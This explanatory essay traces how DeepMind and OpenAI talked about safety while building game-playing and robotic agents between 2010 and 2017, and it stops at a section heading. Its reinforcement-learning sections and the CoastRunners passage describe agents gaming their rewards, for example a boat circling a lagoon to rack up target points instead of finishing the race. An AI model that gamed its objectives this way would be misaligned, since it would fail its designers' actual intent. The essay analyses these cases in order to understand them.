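# How developers of early game-playing and robotic AI agents spoke about safety, and what followed

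## How these agents learn, and what their makers could say about safety

Between 2010 and 2021, two companies, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, trained artificial intelligence (AI) systems to play Atari games, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and to handle objects with a robot hand. Both companies said they wanted AI to be safe and to benefit people. These systems were agents, programs that observe an environment and choose actions in it. None could do much outside its own game or laboratory, but both companies saw them as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

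Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research is meant to keep them from doing harm. Training a program to win at Go seems to be capability research, but its developers may still comment on how the work relates to the risks of AI. Such comments are the work's safety framing, and two laboratories can frame very similar results quite differently.

### Learning from reward

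All of these agents learned at least partly by reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a toy world that amounts to a corridor of five cells. With the cells numbered 1 to 5, an agent starting in cell 3 can step left or right. The game ends when it reaches cell 1 or cell 5. Stepping into cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The state is the cell the agent occupies, the action is the step it takes, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

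A good policy is one with a high expected discounted return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, going two steps right from cell 3 gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that first steps left and then turns round needs four steps, for a lower return of 0.9³ = 0.729. The two routes would be worth the same if γ were 1. With γ = 0, only the reward for the next step would count, so from cell 3 neither direction would be better than the other.

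The agent starts without a map. In Q-learning, the variety DeepMind used on Atari games, the agent keeps an estimate of the return for each pair of state and action. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the agent wanders at random. The first time it steps from cell 4 into cell 5, its estimate for "right, from cell 4" rises to 1. The next time it steps from cell 3 to cell 4, it adds the reward for that step, which is 0, to 0.9 times its best estimate for cell 4, and gets 0.9 for "right, from cell 3". The value of the goal spreads backwards in this way, one cell at a time. The agent must also try random actions occasionally, or it may never find a better route than the one it knows. A table of estimates is enough for a corridor but not for a video game, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate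 the returns from the pixels on the screen.

A designer put the 1 in cell 5. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens in the environment into the score the agent trains on, and Murphy points out that the whole method relies on a person to define it. Defining it is harder than it looks. In Murphy's example, the designer of a football-playing agent adds a small bonus for touching the ball. The agent can learn to keep touching the ball and backing off, without ever trying to win. Earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called specification gaming.

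A designer can add bonuses without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to the next state s′. The agent then loses on leaving the ball what it gained on reaching it (exactly so when γ = 1). This protects against a badly chosen bonus, but it doesn't correct errors in the original reward function.

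Designers had to make choices about the reward even in video games, which come with a score. Mnih and colleagues used the change in the game score as the reward, but because scores differ so much from game to game, they set every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 during training. They acknowledged that this left the agent unable to tell a large gain from a small one.

### Self-play and simulation

Self-play means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole family of methods with one scheme, in which the trainer keeps a pool of policies, trains a new one against opponents drawn from the pool, adds it to the pool, and then recalculates how often to draw each opponent. The pool matters because some games have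 no single best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that only plays its latest self can move from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock, beating its predecessor each time without getting better overall. Self-play also takes a great deal of computing and can still settle on a poor strategy. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, had reached a superhuman level through self-play some twenty years before the Atari paper, though Mnih and colleagues note that early attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went less well.

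Simulation-to-real transfer means training a controller in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. Real robots are slow and they break, while a computer can run thousands of simulated ones at once, faster than real time. But no simulator copies physics exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) identifies physical contact as a key source of error, because real materials deform and friction changes with speed, while simulators use simple approximations to save computing time. A controller that learned to grip under those approximations may let a real object slip. It may also have scored well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. The survey measures the loss as a performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected discounted return of the same policy π in each world. One remedy is domain randomisation, in which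 engineers vary friction, mass and other properties of the simulation from run to run. The policy then has to work across many slightly different worlds, which makes it more likely to work in the real one.

### Why games and robots

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, which cost almost nothing to run in a game. A game also has a score, or at least a winner, so researchers can tell whether a change to the method helped. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says that researchers have used games to test AI for decades and sought more complex ones as their systems improved. In StarCraft, for instance, players must make decisions with limited information, and DeepMind (2019) called such games "an excellent training ground" later that year.

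Games were also attractive for their variety. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) recalled that people had once expected chess to lead to the algorithms of human-level intelligence. Chess instead produced a fast search through enormous numbers of moves, which was of little use for anything else. A single method that learns dozens of different games is much harder to build from tricks that suit only one. Mnih and colleagues therefore used the same network design and settings for all seven of their games. In the technical goals it published in June, OpenAI (2016) called games "virtual mini-worlds" and robotics a good testbed for many challenges in AI, and it planned to train one agent to solve a wide variety of games. It added that its projects were meant not just to solve the problems but to develop general learning algorithms along the way.

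The main programmes, by date:

- 2010: DeepMind starts work in London; Google buys it in 2014, according to Partnership on AI's *DeepMind*, a short company profile.
- 2013: DeepMind publishes its Atari agent, which later learns 49 games by Google DeepMind's own count.
- 2015: OpenAI announces itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company.
- 2015–2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats professional Go players, among them a world champion.
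- 2016: OpenAI releases Gym and Universe, two collections of environments for training agents.
- 2016–2019: OpenAI builds bots for Dota 2, a team battle game.
- 2016–2021: OpenAI works on robots, and above all on a hand that manipulates objects.
- 2017–2019: DeepMind takes on StarCraft II in August 2017, as The Next Web's *How DeepMind’s AI defeated top players at StarCraft II* (2019) recounts, and presents AlphaStar in January 2019.
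- 2019: OpenAI publishes its hide-and-seek agents, which compete in teams in a simulated world.

### Four ways to frame the work

The developers' remarks on safety fall into four kinds. The laboratories did not sort them this way, and a single document can contain more than one kind.

A developer can say that the setting is harmless, since a Go program that goes wrong only loses a game. In robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues list safety among the advantages of simulation, but they also warn that a controller that has learned to exploit its simulator's errors can endanger people nearby once it runs on a real machine. Even when an agent never leaves the computer, its harmlessness does not extend to what other people later build with the same method. OpenAI, for example, said that it wanted its work on games to produce general learning algorithms, which are useful outside games.

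Another argument is that careful people should build human-level AI first. In announcing OpenAI, its founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much such AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". When it came within reach, they wrote, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said more plainly that it would "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". If this argument holds, careful people contribute to safety by building better agents, and a result in a video game needs no further justification.

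The argument for careful people developing AGI first holds only if the group is more careful than its rivals, stays so under pressure, and does not speed everyone else up through its own progress. OpenAI began by encouraging its researchers to publish papers and code, which helps rivals too. On an early version of its mission page, OpenAI did expect to create formal processes for keeping technologies private over safety concerns, but only "in the long term". According to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told a court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. That advantage gives everyone else as much reason to hurry as it gives careful people.

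A developer can also present the agent as useful for studying safety. Games suit this purpose because a researcher can watch the play as well as the score, and can rerun failures. For example, Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier method that evolved strategies for Atari games, some of which exploited design flaws in the games. They treat this as a point about a competing technique and draw no safety lesson from it. The claim that an agent is useful for safety research is easier to check than the argument about careful people, because one can find out whether anyone later did the safety experiment and what it found.

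Finally, many documents contain no statement on safety. The introduction to the Atari paper discusses sparse and delayed rewards and the statistics of the training data, but not risk. DeepMind's profile for the Partnership on AI describes programs that "can learn to solve any complex problem without needing to be taught how" and does not mention safety. OpenAI files its page of technical goals under "Safety" and opens it with the mission of building safe AI, yet none of the four goals (a metric, a household robot, a language agent and a game-playing agent) discusses risk. The closest the page comes is a metric for how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal" and a plan for the language agent to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. These omissions are weak evidence about what the researchers believed, because technical papers follow conventions about what to cover and the researchers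 may have raised worries elsewhere.

### Statements, recollections and testimony

The evidence for what developers thought about safety comes from different times, which affects how reliable it is. A statement from the time is the best guide to what a laboratory wanted the public to hear before anyone knew how the work would turn out, though it may not match what the founders believed in private. Researchers also need the statement's original wording. On OpenAI's website today, the announcement of December 2015 says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the day it came out, and there the phrase ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. At some point the sentence lost "safely", its only word about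 safety, so a reader who relied on the current page would get the original framing wrong.

Hindsight affects later recollections. Google DeepMind now introduces itself as a team building AI "safely and responsibly" and presents its history as a series of breakthroughs beginning with Atari. That account is good evidence of the order of events and of how the company wants to appear now, but not of what the Atari team had in mind in 2013.

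Sworn testimony is recollection too, but witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and opposing lawyers can question them. Much of the testimony about OpenAI's early years comes from co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had told her, untruthfully in her view, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

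Witnesses still have interests and faulty memories, and documents can contradict them. Musk testified that he had wanted an open-source non-profit as a "counterpoint" to Google, whose co-founder Larry Page he thought cared too little about AI safety (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). But he had proposed a for-profit component in 2015, before OpenAI launched (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). The claim in court that Musk "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough" was not testimony, since it came from OpenAI's lawyer, who was not under oath.

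The trial also dealt little with safety itself. The judge told the lawyers that it was not a trial on the safety risks of AI, and the jury's rejection of the suit in May 2026, reported by Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, did not settle who had been more careful. The judge did admit one piece of evidence related to safety, a photograph of a trophy shaped like a golden donkey's backside. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* reports that Dario Amodei, then a team lead for AI safety at OpenAI, had helped award the trophy to an intern years earlier, after Musk called the intern a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a company meeting.

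## DeepMind's Atari agent and the promised ethics board (2010–2016)

DeepMind's founders were talking about AGI before they had an agent to show. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, spoke about how to build it at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference in San Francisco. According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine 1843, Hassabis mainly wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. He succeeded, and Thiel put in £1.4m of DeepMind's first £2m. Hassabis founded DeepMind that November with Shane Legg, an AI researcher he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from his school days.

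DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Under that plan, general AI would come first and then find cures for diseases. Hassabis told the writer Martin Ford, in a book of interviews published by Packt, that "games are just our training domain" and that the aim was general algorithms for real-world problems. In a lecture that the University of Oxford (2016) put online, he compared DeepMind to an Apollo programme for AI and said it had joined Google to speed up its mission.

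### From pixels to joystick moves

DeepMind's first well-known result was the deep Q-network, or DQN, a 2013 agent that played Atari games. An Atari screen is 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. The program converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it and cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels. It then stacked the last four frames, because a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

The stack goes into a neural network. Two layers slide small filters over it to pick out patterns (16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, then 32 of 4 × 4), and a layer of 256 units combines the results. The last layer has one output for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 in total. Each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. DQN computes all the Q-values in one pass, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an input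 and had to run the network once for every action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Training follows the same rule as in the corridor example of the previous section, but it adjusts the network's weights, written θ, instead of entries in a table. For each move from state s to state s′, the program computes a target y and then shifts the weights to reduce the squared error:

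y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

error = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 0.5 in some position in Breakout. The agent moves left and scores nothing, and the best action in the new position has a value of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The estimate was 0.22 below the target, so the update raises it a little. If the move ends the game, the target is the reward alone.

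The network makes learning less stable because changing its weights alters its estimates for many states at once, whereas changing one entry in a table doesn't affect the others. Mnih and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown Q-learning with such networks could diverge, meaning that the estimates move further and further from sensible values, and that most of the field had then turned to simpler linear models.

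DeepMind's main remedy in 2013 was experience replay. The program stores each move as a record of the state, action, reward and next state, in a memory that holds the most recent million frames. Each update uses 32 records picked at random. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an agent that learned from them in order would learn much the same thing repeatedly. It could also get stuck, because an agent that currently prefers to go left sees mostly the left side of the screen, and what it learns there decides where it goes next. Picking records at random from a long memory averages over many past ways of playing and lets the program use each record more than once. The scheme was crude in that it treated every record as equally important and always discarded the oldest. According to Hodson, Hassabis had already told the Singularity Summit that the brain learns by replaying experiences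 during sleep and that AI researchers should copy this.

The version DeepMind published in Nature in February 2015 added a second remedy, the target network. In the 2013 algorithm, the same weights produced both the estimate and the target, so an update that raised the estimate could also raise the target, and the target kept shifting as the network trained. The 2015 agent computed its targets with an older copy of the network and refreshed that copy only every 10,000 updates, so the targets for any given record stayed fixed between refreshes.

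At the start of training the agent chose every action at random. The share of random actions fell to one in ten over the first million frames and stayed there for the remaining nine million. To save computing time, the agent chose a new action only on every fourth frame. In Space Invaders it chose one on every third frame, because the four-frame schedule made the blinking lasers invisible. This was the only setting that differed between games.

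### What the agent could and could not play

The 2013 paper compares the agent's average scores with those from random play and those of an expert human after about two hours of playing each game. In the last column of this table, the random score counts as 0% and the human score as 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
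| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues describe the Beam Rider result as close to human performance, which is generous. They acknowledge that the agent was far from human level in the bottom three games, which they say need a strategy that extends over a long time. The agent lost to an earlier program only in Space Invaders. That program, which evolved its strategies with help from a hand-built object detector, scored 1,720 in its best game, compared with 1,075 for DQN.

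The Nature version played 49 games. It beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional player's level in over half, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. It fell well short of a person in many of the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders and dodge a skull to fetch a key before scoring anything, it got no points.

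Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, blame the way such agents explore. Q-learning has no value to pass back to earlier moves until the agent finds a reward by chance. If reaching the first reward takes a specific sequence of ten moves, with four choices at each move, random play finds it about once in a million tries. Hosu and Rebedea started their agent from points partway through games that people had played, which put the rewards within its reach. They report large improvements on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, another very hard game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a paper first reported success on a set of 57 games in 2020, using an extra controller that manages the learning in each game.

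Hassabis liked to cite DQN's result on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball would go through and destroy bricks from behind. This showed that an agent given only a score can find a way to raise it that nobody had programmed or described. It wasn't specification gaming, since clearing the wall is the point of the game.

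Hodson is less impressed. He writes that the program would have failed if the paddle had been even slightly higher on the screen, and would have needed thousands more rounds of training to recover. He cites no experiment for this. He also objects that the agent's success depended on a reward function, and real problems rarely come with a single score. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might serve as a score for the climate, but an oil company already measures its success by its share price.

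### Legg's warning and Hassabis's ladder

DeepMind's founders were concerned about what might come after the Atari agent. They didn't claim that the agent itself was dangerous, and it wasn't, because it failed when a game's layout changed. In a 2011 interview, two years before the first Atari paper, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, according to a Time profile of him. He gave a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050.

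Legg also called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. When Google bought DeepMind, NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* put that phrase next to his remark that human extinction will probably occur and that technology will likely play a part. His full answer was more tentative. He distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years. For the first he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

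The interviewer also asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI. Legg replied that researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so they would have to secure a machine they couldn't yet describe. He thought some theory was worth doing early, but that the analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. This is a serious argument for putting "solve intelligence" first, and the best one. Nobody in 2011 could have run a safety experiment on DQN. But researchers can also study a type of system, and check that it is safe, without racing to build the most capable example. Legg's argument supports building something to learn from, but it doesn't settle how fast to go or when to stop.

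Asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within about five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception "and transfer understanding across games". DQN made some progress on the first part but none on the second, because DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so nothing learned in Pong carried over to Breakout. Legg also feared that once large companies and governments took the risk seriously, they might secretly panic and start an arms race. Less than three years after giving these answers, he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google.

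Such talk was unusual then. Legg told Time that he often brought up how soon AGI might arrive, and what it might put at risk, to see how people reacted, "because a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He was recalling this after the subject had become respectable, but the 2011 interview supports his account.

Hassabis took a lighter tone with the press. In *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), a December profile in MIT Technology Review, he said that AI could be "amazing for humanity" and would speed up the search for cures. He also said, in a passage that 9to5Google reprinted, that people at Google need to be aware of the possible downsides of advanced AI. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he added, laughing. "But we are on the first rungs of the ladder."

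The joke combines two framings from the previous section, that Atari is harmless and that it is the start of something that may not be. The profile presented his plans for an ethics board as a strong sign that he expected to progress quickly.

### The terms of the sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $500 million to $650 million, depending on the report. According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell, because he had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind Google's money and computers while leaving it a separate entity.

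Google agreed to create a safety and ethics review board, a condition that was public from the start and that NZEdge called unusual. In a January 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Hassabis said Google had also agreed to a condition that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google adopted a company-wide policy on weapons more than three years after that interview.

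Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics research group at California Polytechnic State University, as saying that the board should only raise issues that software designers might overlook. One machine learning researcher told the news site Re/code that the idea of a board smacked of "self-aggrandizement", since the field was a very long way from needing to worry about the ethics of AI.

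The contract went much further than Lin's suggestion, if Hodson's sources are right. He reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that technology might exist. One person familiar with the deal told him it gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable and potentially most dangerous work. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

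Hodson's account of the agreement is the most detailed, but it calls for some caution. Most of the 25 people he interviewed spoke anonymously. Hassabis refused to be interviewed, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". The company didn't deny that the agreement existed. But without the text, outsiders can't tell how the contract defined AGI, who would decide that DeepMind had built it, or what would happen if Google disagreed.

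### What became of the board

Hassabis was still setting up the board in December 2014, almost a year after the sale. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes an August 2015 meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as the first and only meeting of a "safety council" that Google's Larry Page had agreed to create with Musk as a member. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff at the time, recalled that Musk came away thinking the council was worthless and that Google's leaders did not intend to do anything that would limit their power.

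This account came from Musk's side years later, and Musk had reason to remember the meeting that way, since four months after it he helped launch OpenAI as a rival to Google. It is unclear whether this council was the Ethics Board in Hodson's contract, because the accounts name different members.

According to Hassabis, an internal ethics board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople existed by March 2016. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Tom Simonite's profile for MIT Technology Review, reports that Hassabis expected to disclose the members' names "shortly" and wanted to convene a similar external board shared by several companies. He also said that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments. "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about," he told Simonite, and he described the board's work so far as more about "getting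 everyone up to speed". The names were still not public three years later, when Hodson wrote.

In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, which built a program to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the work needed medical records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of outsiders to oversee it. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he worried that the panel was window-dressing. According to Hodson's sources, Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, argued that its members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged.

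In November 2018, Google absorbed DeepMind Health into its own new health division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and to Hodson the promise seemed broken. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for its other products. The panel that had been reviewing DeepMind Health had no power to stop the takeover.

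DeepMind's AGI research had better protection on paper, but it depended just as heavily on Google's money. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282m. It spent £200m on staff alone, while it billed other companies in Google's parent group £54m. Hodson thought that Hassabis's real leverage came from his researchers, who were loyal to him and might leave if Google interfered, and from the good publicity that DeepMind's results brought Google.

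That leverage was not enough to win DeepMind independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure. One idea was a structure like those non-profits use, on the grounds that a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google had ended the talks, and DeepMind had told its staff in April. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

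### Foresight, or a promise without enforcement

There is good evidence that the founders saw the problem early. Legg's warnings date from 2011, when they could do little for his reputation among other researchers. DeepMind made the board a condition of the sale while its best agent was still losing badly at Space Invaders, and few start-ups would use their bargaining power to prepare for a technology that did not exist. DeepMind also did some of the work that Legg had thought premature in 2011, using simple games in 2017 to study whether AI systems could learn to cheat (Meyer, 2017, *Alphabet’s DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break*). Hassabis later urged his competitors to be more careful (Time, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*).

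Hassabis foresaw the danger of advanced AI but also wanted to be the one who built it. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind based on unusual access to the company, Mallaby (2026) portrays him as a pure scientist who also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel on whom a war between two species depends. *Book review*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, describes a tension between these two ambitions and notes that Mallaby does not say whether one man can satisfy both. A board with the power to halt DeepMind's work would have suited Hassabis's caution but hindered his effort to build AI.

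Critics can call the promise empty because there is almost no record of what the board did. Hassabis never released the names he had promised "shortly", and neither profile nor Hodson's article mentions any decision by the board. If all three founders were members, some of the board were reviewing themselves. Defenders can fairly reply that the agreement covered AGI, which DeepMind had not built, so the board had nothing to decide about an agent that played Pong. That excuses the board's inactivity in 2014 and 2015 but not its secrecy, because outsiders have no reason to trust a board whose members they can't identify.

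The long negotiation with Google is the most telling evidence, and it supports both readings. The founders would hardly have spent years afterwards trying to get DeepMind a separate legal structure if they had asked for a board only for show. They would also have had much less reason to try if the 2014 agreement had really put AGI beyond Google's control. They seem to have meant what they said about the danger, and to have found out after the sale how little they could hold Google to.

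## OpenAI's Gym and Universe, and the first safety experiments on games (2016–2017)

While DeepMind's founders tried to settle in advance who would control AGI, OpenAI's founders promised to share it. OpenAI said in its December 2015 announcement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills".

### The technical goals of June 2016

Six months later Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk published OpenAI's technical goals. The mission at the top was now to build safe AI and distribute "AI's benefits" as widely as possible, whereas in December the founders had wanted to distribute AI itself. The newer aim is more cautious, because a company can share the benefits of a dangerous system without releasing it, but the four men did not comment on the change. The page's current "Safety" label may have been added later.

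OpenAI's first goal was a "living metric" of progress, made up of games, robotics and language tasks in a common format so that a single agent could attempt them all. The other three goals were a household robot (the work ended up focusing on a robot hand), a language agent and a game-playing agent. OpenAI chose these three for their potential to improve results on the metric, so a project counted as good if it would make agents more capable.

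The page doesn't mention risk or say what would make OpenAI withhold a result or stop. It mentions reliability once, as something a general-purpose robot would need. The four men did promise to share their thoughts on OpenAI's governance later that year.

The metric could have covered part of the safety problem, because an agent that pursued something other than its user's goal should score badly on it. But OpenAI planned to build the metric from environments that give a numerical reward, and that reward reflects what the user intended only if someone has written the reward function correctly. Later that year, OpenAI found a boat-racing game whose reward function did not match the intended goal.

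### Gym and Universe

The environments for the metric were to come from Gym, an open-source collection that OpenAI had released in April 2016. The first environments included Atari games, Go on a 9 × 9 board, simulated robots and small exercises such as adding long numbers. They all worked the same way, so a researcher could try one learning program on all of them with little rewriting. Gym put the environment in a starting position and gave the agent a first observation. Each time the agent chose an action, Gym returned the next observation, the reward, a flag that showed whether the episode was over, and some extra information for the researcher.

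In *OpenAI Gym* (2016), Brockman, Cheung and colleagues explain that they supplied environments but no agent so that researchers could build agents however they liked. They wanted people to report how fast an agent learns as well as its final score, because anyone with enough computers can raise the final score. They gave an environment a new version number whenever it changed, so that nobody would compare results from two different tasks. Users could post results on a public scoreboard, and OpenAI asked them to include their code and a description of the method. Other people could then check whether a program had learned something general or whether its makers had merely tuned it to the test.

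The paper doesn't mention safety. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) notes that Gym contained a few safety tasks, on interrupting an agent and on supervising one with little effort, but that all of them used the same toy problem of balancing a pole on a cart. Gym's main effect was to make reinforcement learning research easier for everybody, careless and careful developers alike. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on the updated version of Gym, describes the original as the de facto standard in the field.

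Universe, released on 5 December 2016, extended Gym to almost any computer program. The agent saw the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) lists a thousand environments, among them Flash games, the driving and crime game GTA V, and 80 small browser tasks ranging from clicking a button to answering an email in a mock inbox. In one early test, an agent learned Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People who played the same version at four times normal speed scored −11.

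OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience of some programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly, which it said would be "a major step towards general intelligence". It pointed out that AlphaGo could beat anyone at Go, but nobody could explain another board game to it and expect it to play. The announcement looks forward to agents that manage people's email and has no passage on safety. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) reported that OpenAI hoped more useful AI would win wider acceptance. Jack Clark, who worked on the launch, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI (2016) that the effort OpenAI had put into Universe suggested that the new contest in AI was over environments and computing power, although people had assumed it was over data.

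Gym could read an Atari game's score from the game's memory, but each Flash game in Universe stored its score differently. OpenAI therefore trained a neural network to read the score off the screen and used that number as the reward. At launch, only 100 of the thousand Flash games had a reward function. In those games, the agent trained on the displayed score, which the game's designer had chosen to entertain people who already knew what the game was about.

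### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), published sixteen days after Universe, describes what happened when researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game from OpenAI's internal benchmark for racing games. Clark wrote the post with Dario Amodei, and both later helped found the AI company Anthropic.

Most people think the goal of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human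 players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose each target is worth 10 points and a game lasts 60 seconds. A boat that races properly hits 25 targets and earns a bonus of 50 for finishing:

racing: 25 × 10 + 50 = 300

A lap of the lagoon takes 5 seconds and knocks over three targets, so a boat that circles for the whole game completes 12 laps:

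circling: 12 × 3 × 10 = 360

Circling in the lagoon scores 20% more than racing. A finishing bonus of more than 110 points would make racing score higher, but if the game lasted two minutes, circling would earn 720 points and the bonus would have to exceed 470. With no time limit, and an agent that gives later rewards the same weight as early ones, no bonus would be big enough. The designer would also have to know about the lagoon before calculating the bonus.

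DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a shaping reward, like the bonus for touching the ball in the football example, and said they changed which policy was best. If the bonuses had been calculated by the formula in the first section (with γ = 1), a full lap of the lagoon would have earned nothing.

Clark and Amodei call the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. But they say people often can't write down exactly what they want an agent to do, so they reward something easier to measure, which can lead to dangerous actions. They suggest having the agent imitate human players, having people rate its behaviour, or training it on many similar games so it learns that the goal of a race is to finish. They add that the last approach might fail, because an agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the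 road never matters much.

The case is convincing partly because OpenAI was trying to measure progress, not produce a failure, when a sensible-looking reward gave the wrong result. The case also shows that specification gaming doesn't require a clever agent, since this one only had to try many things and repeat whatever scored points. The post doesn't show how common the problem was, because it reports what happened in only one of the benchmark's games.

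### Concrete problems

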